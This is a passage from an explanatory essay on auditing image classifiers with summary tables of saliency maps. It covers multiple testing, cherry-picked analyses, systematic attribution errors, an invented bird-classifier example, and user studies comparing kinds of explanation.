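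Missing names are harder to notice. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (2020) warns that a concept's absence from an explanation doesn't prove that the model ignores it. The reviewer can at least calculate how much of the highlighting falls outside the named parts. If the named parts of a zebra receive only 55 per cent of the highlighting, he should look at the photographs where the largest share falls elsewhere. He should also distrust broad names, because a row called "background" can hide a watermark.

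Adding hundreds of concept names to an explanation isn't a good solution if people have to find the concepts in the pictures. In an experiment with 125 online participants, people recognised 72 per cent of the concepts in a photograph when the list had eight entries, and 57 per cent when it had 32. Ramaswamy and colleagues advise using fewer than 32 concepts in an explanation.

### Fifty features and 72 tables

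A reviewer who tests 50 features that have nothing to do with the model's predictions, each at the usual 5 per cent level, should expect two or three of them to seem important by chance. The probability that at least one will is

$$1 - 0.95^{50} = 92\%$$

If a researcher tests many explanations and reports only the ones that passed, readers can't tell which of them passed by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) cites a well-known 2009 brain-imaging study in which researchers scanned a dead salmon to show why it's necessary to correct for large numbers of tests.

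The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5 per cent threshold by the number of tests, so each of the 50 features has to pass at 0.1 per cent. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), which concerns tests of components inside a model, recommends reporting the uncorrected estimates alongside the corrected intervals. Readers can then see how much of the confidence came from picking the best result.

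Bonferroni's correction is strict and can miss real faults. A less strict option is to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of false findings among those reported. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) uses this approach to screen features inside a language model, and describes its 129 discoveries as containing at most 10 per cent false positives, or about 13. However, the limit applies to the average over many such analyses, so any one list may contain more. Some false findings may be acceptable in a first search, because the reviewer can test each finding again.

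Both corrections count only the tests within one table, but a developer can also make many tables. She can make 72 by varying the explanation method (six options), the way of combining photographs (two), the use of an average or a total, and the list of parts (three). She can then publish the table in which the cactus ranks lowest. This is cherry-picking too, even though every number in the table is correct and the table covers every photograph.

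Mahale shows how much such choices can matter. Mahale varied seven settings of the circuit search on one small language model (GPT-2 small) and one task, using only options that published software already offered. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. The most common statement (41 per cent) was that the behaviour lies in the model's early layers, and the next most common (28 per cent) was that it lies in the late layers. Fixing the most influential setting reduced the share of contradictory pairs of statements only from 73 to 59 per cent. A reviewer may see much less variation in tables of image parts, because they are very different from circuits and Hinns and Martens found fairly similar rankings with six explanation methods. The reviewer can check this by making the table in several ways.

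An outsider will have trouble proving that somebody has cherry-picked a summary. Hinns and colleagues describe a provider who sees all the explanations first, then announces a criterion that ranks his favourite highest. In one of their tests, the provider claimed to prefer explanations with the fewest changes, but secretly avoided any that changed a person's sex, relationship or marital status. An auditor who checked the first ten cases would have found nothing wrong. Among the first 100, eight explanations were worse than another available explanation by the provider's stated criterion. Publishing the code does not solve this, because the code need not include the versions that the provider tried and dropped. Hinns and colleagues therefore put more trust in standard procedures that limit the provider's choices.

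One way to limit them is to write down the settings, with a date, before computing any maps. Mahale did this and also drafted two versions of the abstract, one for each possible outcome. If a report has no such plan, readers can look for settings that change between tables without a stated reason.

### More images don't make the maps faithful

Averaging removes random errors but not systematic ones. Suppose a method gives a hospital tag 10 percentage points too much of the highlighting in every image, and that the figures for single images also vary at random, with a standard deviation of 20 points. The random error of an average over $n$ images is

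$$\frac{20}{\sqrt{n}}$$

so it falls from 4 points with 25 images to 0.4 with 2,500. The 10 points remain. The larger summary is more precise and just as wrong, and its narrow interval may convince readers that the tag matters.

The hospital tags in the tests by Adebayo and colleagues make this a realistic worry. The reviewer can repeat Adebayo and colleagues' random-weights check on the whole table, then add or remove the tag and count how many predictions change.

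### Convincing names for groups of images

When a program groups images, somebody has to say what each group has in common. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested how well people do this. The study used two programs, Domino and PlaneSpot, that search for groups of similar images on which a model makes many mistakes. Fifteen computer science students each saw 12 groups of 20 images and described where the model performs badly. For comparison, some groups were random collections of mistakes. The researchers looked for up to 40 photographs that fitted each description, and counted it as correct if the model's accuracy on them was at least 20 percentage points below its accuracy for that type of object.

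They found enough photographs to check 136 descriptions, and 51 per cent were correct. The rate was 73 per cent for Domino, 49 per cent for PlaneSpot and 35 per cent for the random mistakes. Descriptions that matched at least 15 of the 20 images were no more likely to be correct, at 60 per cent compared with 61 per cent for all descriptions of groups from the two programs. Three students described each group, and all three agreed on only a quarter of the groups that the programs had found.

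Plumb and colleagues explain how a perfectly coherent group can mislead a reviewer. Suppose a model is right about 90 per cent of photographs of zebras with people. A program that searches for mistakes may return only the other 10 per cent. The reviewer sees only wrong predictions in this group and concludes that the model always fails on photographs of zebras with people. To avoid this, he has to look up all the photographs that fit the group's name, including those outside the group.

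Language models can now write these names, which saves labour but doesn't remove the problem. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) points out that a model may give a fluent name to a group that has no meaning to people, and that another model shown the same evidence may approve the name. A better check uses different evidence. In the procedure *The Birth of Knowledge* (2025) describes, a language model names a feature from one set of examples where the feature is active and another where it isn't, then has to sort a new set using only the name. *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) separates two questions that a good name can make hard to tell apart: whether the evidence supports the name, and whether the model uses the thing named.

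Language models can also show confirmation bias. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven language models on a version of Wason's number task. All of them proposed more sets of numbers that fitted their current guess at the rule than sets that contradicted it, and those that tried more contradictory sets tended to find the rule more often. The researchers then told the models either to try a set with an opposite property or to look for two complementary rules. Average success rose from 42 to 56 per cent among the six models that reason at length before answering, but results were mixed for the other five.

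This study measured which tests a model chooses, not how it interprets pictures. A language model that names a group from 20 fixed images chooses no tests, so the finding doesn't apply directly, though that model may well have expectations about what a bird classifier uses. Most of the hidden rules were also broad, and tests that fit the guess are least useful when the rule is broad. All eleven models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

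The finding is more relevant to programs that investigate a classifier on their own. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) presents one called SAIA. A language model experiments with images until it reaches a conclusion, such as "the classifier recognises teddy bears by educational settings". A second copy of the language model then writes descriptions of new teddy bear pictures with and without such a setting, an image generator makes the pictures, and the classifier scores them. The highest scores went to pictures of a child interacting with the bear, so SAIA revised its conclusion.

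SAIA's conclusions improved over successive rounds on 130 artificial models with planted faults. Requiring it to test images without the feature is a sensible safeguard against confirmation bias. But if no conclusion passes within ten rounds, SAIA returns the one that fitted best, and the best of ten attempts will tend to look better than it is. A reviewer should check the final conclusion on images that SAIA has not used.

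### A procedure for reporting

A reviewer can deal with most of these problems by following a fixed routine and publishing each part of it:

1. Write down the claim to be tested and the result that would count against it.
2. State how many images the summary covers and the rule that selected them, such as "100 random test photographs of each species". List any exclusions.
3. Before computing any maps, fix the explanation method, its settings, the list of parts and the formula. Record later changes, with reasons.
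4. Develop the summary on one half of the images and keep the other half unopened.
5. Print the support and an interval beside every score, and include a row for highlighting that falls outside all the named parts.
6. Repeat the scores for each predicted class, for correct and incorrect predictions, and for each source of images.
7. For every row, show a few random maps that fit it and a few random counter-examples. For the cactus, these would be photographs in which a cactus is present but not highlighted.
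8. Run the finished summary once on the unopened half, then test the most important finding by changing images.
9. Report how many versions of the summary exist and how far their results differ.

Johnson and colleagues suggest that seeing counter-examples may help people overcome confirmation bias, but they did not test this. Either way, counter-examples let readers judge how often the rule fails and see what the failures look like.

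### A short review of the bird classifier

The figures in this example are invented. A developer claims that her model recognises gila woodpeckers from the bird itself. The reviewer has 2,000 test photographs, 200 of each species, and randomly splits each species' photographs into two halves. His dated plan specifies Grad-CAM and lists the parts of a photograph. He will reject the claim if a part other than the bird receives more than half of the highlighting in over a fifth of the photographs that the model classifies as gila woodpeckers.

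In the first half, the cactus receives an average of 5 per cent of the highlighting across all ten species, which seems harmless. The breakdown by predicted species reveals the problem, because nearly all of this highlighting is in photographs that the model classified as gila woodpeckers. The reviewer makes no further changes and runs the summary on the second half, where the model predicts "gila woodpecker" 100 times:

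| Part with over half of the highlighting | Photographs | Correct predictions | Accuracy (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cactus | 50 | 45 | 90% (78–97) |
| Bird | 40 | 36 | 90% (76–97) |
| Sky | 3 | 3 | 100% (29–100) |
| No named part | 7 | 6 | 86% (42–100) |

The cactus leads in 50 of 100 photographs, with an interval from 40 to 60 per cent, so the developer's claim fails. The accuracy column alone would not have shown this, because the model does equally well in the rows for the cactus and the bird. The sky has the best score, but that score is based on the weakest evidence.

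The reviewer prints five random maps from each of the larger rows and all three from the sky row. He then looks for counter-examples and finds that 22 of the 40 photographs in the bird row also contain a cactus, so the maps do not always favour the cactus when there is one. He also makes the table in five other ways, and the cactus leads in 42 to 57 photographs, compared with seven when the weights are random.

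He then pastes a cactus into 100 photographs of other species, and the model classifies 38 of them as gila woodpeckers, compared with four when he pastes in a grey rock. Finally, he removes the cactus from the 45 photographs in which it ranked first and the model was right. The model still classifies 17 of them correctly but gets 28 wrong, whereas it gets two wrong when he removes an equally large piece of background instead. He reports that the model can sometimes recognise the species from the bird alone, but that about 28 of its 90 correct predictions for this species depended on the cactus.

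## Whether people judge models better with summaries

The reviewer in the last example was invented and followed his plan perfectly. Real reviewers run out of time, skip steps and misread tables, so only studies with people can show whether summaries make their judgements more accurate.

People's performance with saliency maps alone gives a baseline for assessing summaries. Müller reviewed 68 user studies from 52 publications and found that maps sometimes improved people's performance but often made no difference or even worsened it. When people judged the model, for example by predicting its output or detecting a bias, maps usually helped only where the model was wrong. Maps also helped people classify pictures themselves with the model's assistance, but usually only where the model was right. The choice of explanation method had surprisingly little effect on performance.

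Maps therefore leave a lot of room for improvement, but the review can't show whether summaries improve on them, because Müller excluded explanations of a model's behaviour across many images, which researchers usually call global explanations. She also excluded studies that measured only people's trust or understanding.

### Practitioners who had both

Balayn and colleagues gave 18 machine-learning practitioners an hour each with their faulty bird classifier. According to the brief, an intern had built the model from pictures found through Google and then left, and the company wanted to know whether it could release the model and what needed fixing. Six participants had built at most one image model, five had less than four years of experience with such models, and seven had more.

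The participants used a screen divided into tabs. They could click a cell of the confusion matrix to see its photographs and saliency maps, browse SECA's summaries, search for a feature such as "cactus", or read how an expert would recognise each species. They thought aloud while the researchers noted which tabs they used.

Participants got one point for identifying a fault and proposing a suitable correction, and half a point for describing a fault well without a suitable correction. The average was 3.5 points, and the best participants scored 7. About two thirds met the researchers' standard for success. The scores don't show how many faults people would find by themselves, because the researchers raised four specific failures for discussion after a period of free exploration. Their charts also leave out three experienced participants who found fewer than two faults and had little interest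 in examining the model's features. If the average leaves them out too, it is higher than the average for all 18 participants.

The participants mostly started from mistakes visible in the confusion matrix. They did not think of hidden failures unless the researchers prompted them, though some came across one by accident. Clicking on a mistake also opened the correct predictions for the two species, and some participants noticed that the maps for those predictions highlighted the background. Others opened the summaries without looking for anything in particular and were surprised to find "water" or "branch" among the features of a bird classifier. Five participants used the summaries this way, to check quickly whether the features made sense.

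One participant, who had the summaries available in another tab throughout, concluded from a few images that the model relied too heavily on colour for most species. This was partly right, because the researchers had planted colour faults for two species, the monk parakeet and the pine grosbeak. But the participant then looked at pictures of other species for support, without working out which colours and species were affected or looking for other faults. Balayn and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias.

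Some participants formed a wrong hypothesis from very few images, did not check it, and proposed a correction for a fault the model did not have. They said the summaries could have prevented such mistakes, which is plausible but only an opinion. Others assumed that whatever the map highlighted in a correct prediction must be a legitimate feature, and therefore dismissed the features behind wrong predictions as irrelevant. They reconsidered when the researchers warned them.

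The summaries also led to mistakes. Participants picked out interesting features that had very low support and did not represent most images. Many preferred summaries restricted to two species because these are easier to relate to a particular mistake. But a feature that separates two species may hardly matter across all ten, and only one participant noticed this.

In some cases people needed both kinds of explanation. The summaries showed that the model associated red with pine grosbeaks, but participants had to look at the photograph to find out why it had classified an American goldfinch as a pine grosbeak. The brightness in the photograph made the yellow bird look red. The summary had no entry for brightness, so it could not have explained the mistake.

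The study provides useful examples of how summaries help and mislead, but it can't show how much they contributed, because every participant had access to both summaries and saliency maps. Comparing the people who used the summaries with those who didn't would not solve this. Most of the experienced participants kept to the saliency maps they already knew, so any difference in the results could come from their experience.

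### Predicting zebras

Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021), in *Best of both worlds*, assigned 78 machine-learning researchers and practitioners to different explanations. They showed participants 40 photographs and asked them to guess whether a network trained on ImageNet would label each one "zebra". Everyone received basic information about the network, such as its accuracy and some training images.

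One group got no explanation. A second group saw a summary of how much six concepts, including "striped", "savannah" and "horse shape", generally contributed to the network's zebra score. A third group saw this summary and how much each concept contributed to the score for the photograph they were judging. The table gives the percentage of correct guesses.

| Photographs | No explanation | Summary only | Summary and single-image explanations |
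|---|---|---|---|
| All 40 | 69 | 65 | 82 |
| Network right (19) | 66 | 66 | 84 |
| Network wrong (11) | 68 | 68 | 74 |
| People disagreed about the animal (10) | 65 | 58 | 72 |

The summary alone did not help and may have done slight harm ($p = 0.03$ before correcting for multiple comparisons). Adding single-image explanations raised accuracy by 17 percentage points. Where the network was wrong, the improvement was small and not statistically significant, although a reviewer looking for faults cares most about these cases. (The breakdown can't be exact, because 69 per cent in the first row is higher than all three of the figures below it.)

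No group had single-image explanations alone, so the improvement may depend on having both kinds. The result is therefore not evidence that single-image explanations are better than summaries. Some participants said they had used the summary to decide how much weight to give each concept in the photograph. The task also favoured single-image explanations, and Schrouff and colleagues acknowledge that it was "inherently local". The summary was the same for all 40 photographs, many of them unusual, so participants could learn little from it about any particular one.

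The single-image explanations may also have revealed the network's prediction. A concept's score measures how much it contributed to the network's zebra output for that photograph. When that output is close to zero, there is little to divide among the concepts, so their scores tend to be close to zero too. For a cross between a zebra and a donkey, every score was zero and the network did not predict "zebra". A participant could do well by guessing "no" whenever all the score bars were short, without learning anything about why the network made its predictions. Some participants did wonder whether zero scores were a sign that the network had not predicted "zebra".

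The same paper shows how a summary can mislead because of the way it is calculated. TCAV, the concept method that Adebayo and colleagues tested on dog-breed classifiers, counts how often a small step towards a concept raises a class's score. It ignores the size of the effect, so a concept that raises the score by a trivial amount in every image gets the highest possible value. Schrouff and colleagues trained a network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones, whatever their colour, yet TCAV rated colour as significant in two of the network's three layers. Schrouff and colleagues then replaced the count with an average of the contributions, which gave irrelevant concepts values close to zero. They used this version in the zebra study.

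### Automatic concepts against a plain grid

A summary should also be more useful than looking at many pictures and the model's predictions. Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?* with two invented animals built from blocks. One pair of legs is shifted inwards on a Peeky and outwards on a Stretchy. Because the animals were invented, participants could not rely on prior knowledge.

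The researchers trained a network on pictures in which blue animals were more often Peekies and red ones more often Stretchies, but only when the legs' position was ambiguous. The shape of the blocks also tended to differ between the two classes. The background colour and the animal's posture were unrelated to the class. To check what the network had learned, the researchers changed one property at a time. Moving the legs changed the prediction in 42 per cent of cases, changing the animal's colour in 7 per cent and the shape of the blocks in 4 per cent. Changing the background flipped 3 per cent of predictions, but in no consistent direction.

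They then showed 240 people one of three displays and asked which properties were relevant to the network:

- The grid showed 50 random pictures in five columns, from those the network was very sure were Peekies to those it was very sure were Stretchies. It included no explanations.
- The concept display showed groups of pictures that a program had put together from the network's internal activations, with the matching regions highlighted.
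- The counterfactual display showed how each picture would have to change for the network to change its prediction.

The researchers analysed 192 responses after excluding people who had misunderstood the task. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Guessing would score 50%.

| Property | Relevant to the network? | Grid | Concepts | Counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the legs | Yes | 86 | 46 | 100 |
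| Animal's colour | Yes | 59 | 32 | 82 |
| Shape of the blocks | Yes | 93 | 32 | 90 |
| Background colour | No | 96 | 19 | 79 |
| Posture | No | 70 | 32 | 71 |
| All five | | 81 | 32 | 85 |

People shown automatically found concepts did much worse than people shown the plain grid, and worse than chance. The concepts seem to have misled them, as 81 per cent wrongly called the background relevant and 68 per cent wrongly dismissed the animal's colour. Overall performance did not differ significantly between the grid and the counterfactuals.

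The participants' written answers suggest why the concepts misled them. Many expected a relevant feature to be highlighted completely and consistently, but the highlighting often covered the whole animal. Colour, shape and posture all occupy the same pixels, so highlighting a region can't distinguish between them. Sixt and colleagues designed the animals to expose this weakness and predicted the result before collecting the data. A Segment Attribution Table would have the same problem, since it assigns one number to the whole body. SECA might do better, because its crowd workers can write down "red" as well as "body".

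The concept display also lacked much of what makes a summary useful. It had no counts or names, and its five concepts correlated only weakly with the network's output (0.21 to 0.34). The result is strong evidence against showing people unlabelled groups of highlighted regions, but much weaker evidence about tables with supports and error rates.

The study gives a reason to expect that counts would help. Many participants thought a property could matter only if every picture fit the pattern, so they ruled out colour as soon as they saw a blue Stretchy. Most who reasoned this way missed the colour bias with all three displays. A table of how often the network labels blue and red animals as Peekies would show a tendency even when it has exceptions, but the researchers did not test one.

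### Grouped mistakes against random ones

Johnson and colleagues report the comparison most favourable to summaries. Their students described groups of images from Domino, PlaneSpot or a random draw of mistakes. Each student saw all three kinds in random order without knowing which was which, so differences in the students' ability can't easily explain the result.

Domino led to significantly more correct descriptions than random mistakes did, while PlaneSpot's smaller advantage was not statistically significant. The ranking of the three stayed the same when the researchers changed how large a drop in accuracy they required. Grouping mistakes can therefore help people find where a model fails, depending on which program does the grouping.

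The students could not tell which program helped them more. They found groups from both programs easier to describe than random mistakes, with no significant difference between the programs. On average, they thought their description fitted 12.9 of the 20 images in a Domino group and 12.8 in a PlaneSpot group, compared with 8.8 for random mistakes. Several said they would have liked to see more images to check their description.

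Participants had to say where the model makes mistakes, not why it makes correct predictions, so the study can't show whether grouping helps people find failures that correct predictions hide.

### Preference and trust

It is easier to ask people what they think of an explanation than to measure how accurately they judge the model, but two studies from 2025 show why their opinions are a poor substitute. In *Interactivity x Explainability*, Panigrahi, Jinturkar and colleagues (2025) gave 24 people mock-ups of explanations for single bird photographs. Some were static, and others let people hide unimportant parts, point at a region to see its name, or edit the bird and watch the explanation change. Participants preferred the version that named regions to the static one, but their ratings of how well they understood the model did not differ significantly between the versions.

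Half of the 24 participants found the editing overwhelming, but 20 thought it useful for understanding how the model reasons. In 61 of 72 trials, they changed one part of the bird at a time and undid the change before trying another, without being told to. Reviewers should test their suspicions the same way. However, Panigrahi and colleagues warn that people might also keep editing until the explanation fits what they already believed. The study did not test whether this happens, and it included no summaries.

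Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025), in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, ran a series of studies on trust with 818 people who were not experts in machine learning. Participants saw explanations of individual decisions by loan-approval models, some of which were biased. The better people understood a biased model, the less they trusted it, largely because they noticed the bias. Measuring success by higher trust would therefore have rated the clearest explanations as the worst.

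Making the model fairer raised trust by 0.44 standard deviations. But trust also rose by 0.19 standard deviations when the researchers changed the display so that people noticed less of the bias, although the model was as biased as before. Kaufman and colleagues worked with tables of personal data and tested no summaries, but the same problem could arise with images. A summary of the bird classifier that has a row for the cactus should make people trust the model less, while one that includes the cactus in "background" might make them trust it more.

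### Selection, reading and search

The case for summaries is strongest against cherry-picking, because a developer can't choose the ten best maps if a table covers all 1,000 test photographs. But participants in Balayn and colleagues' study gave too much weight to rare features, so a reader who ignores the supports can still draw a conclusion from three photographs. In Sixt and colleagues' study, participants who saw a grid of random pictures with no explanations gave 81 per cent correct answers. A random selection may therefore provide much of the benefit with far less work, at least for faults common enough to appear in it.

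There is much less reason to think that summaries reduce biased reading. With SECA, crowd workers label the highlights, but the reviewer still has to decide what "green" or "water" implies about the model, and only four of the 18 practitioners questioned whether the labels on highlighted pixels reflected what the model used. Without labels, people have to interpret whole groups of pictures, which they often did badly in the experiments by Sixt and colleagues and by Johnson and colleagues.

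Like HIVE, these experiments can't separate confirmation bias from other causes of error. Sixt and colleagues deliberately chose animals that nobody had any beliefs about. This made their comparison cleaner but removed the bias that a summary is supposed to correct.

The evidence that summaries reduce biased search is encouraging but limited. A list of features can include one that a reviewer would never have looked for, as "water" was for some of the practitioners. However, they had to open the list to see it, and most began with the model's mistakes. A tool could show a summary of the correct predictions first, so that reviewers see possible hidden failures before they form a theory about the visible ones. Since a prompt from the researchers also made participants think of hidden failures, a written reminder might help nearly as much.

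### The missing experiment

None of the studies above randomly assigned people to summaries or single-image explanations of the same model and then asked whether the model works for acceptable reasons. An experiment that did this would need at least four groups:

| Group | Predictions | Random saliency maps | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | No |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | Yes |
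| 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

All groups should have the same time, and the researchers should plant the faults so that they know the right answers. Some models must be sound, because otherwise people who reject everything would get a perfect score. A simple measure is the share of faulty models a group rejects minus the share of sound models it rejects. A group that rejects 80 per cent of the faulty models and 60 per cent of the sound ones scores 20 points, while one that rejects 60 and 10 per cent respectively scores 50.

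With a few additions, the researchers could study the three problems separately. To study cherry-picking, they could show a fifth group maps chosen by someone paid to make the model look good. To study biased reading, they could first tell half of each group a false rumour, such as "this model is known to rely on the background", and measure how much it changes their verdicts. To study biased search, they could let participants open more pictures while the software records whether they choose ones that might prove them wrong.

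The experiment would have to be larger than most of those above. Suppose each person judges one faulty model, and summaries raise the share who recognise the fault from 50 to 70 per cent. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5 per cent level, each group needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times (0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.7 \times 0.3)}{(0.7 - 0.5)^2} \approx 90$$

people, and as many again would have to judge the sound models. With groups of 25, about the size that Schrouff and colleagues used, the difference would have to be around 35 percentage points. Researchers can manage with fewer people if each one judges several models, but participants who have found one planted fault will start looking for the next, which a reviewer with a single model has no reason to do.
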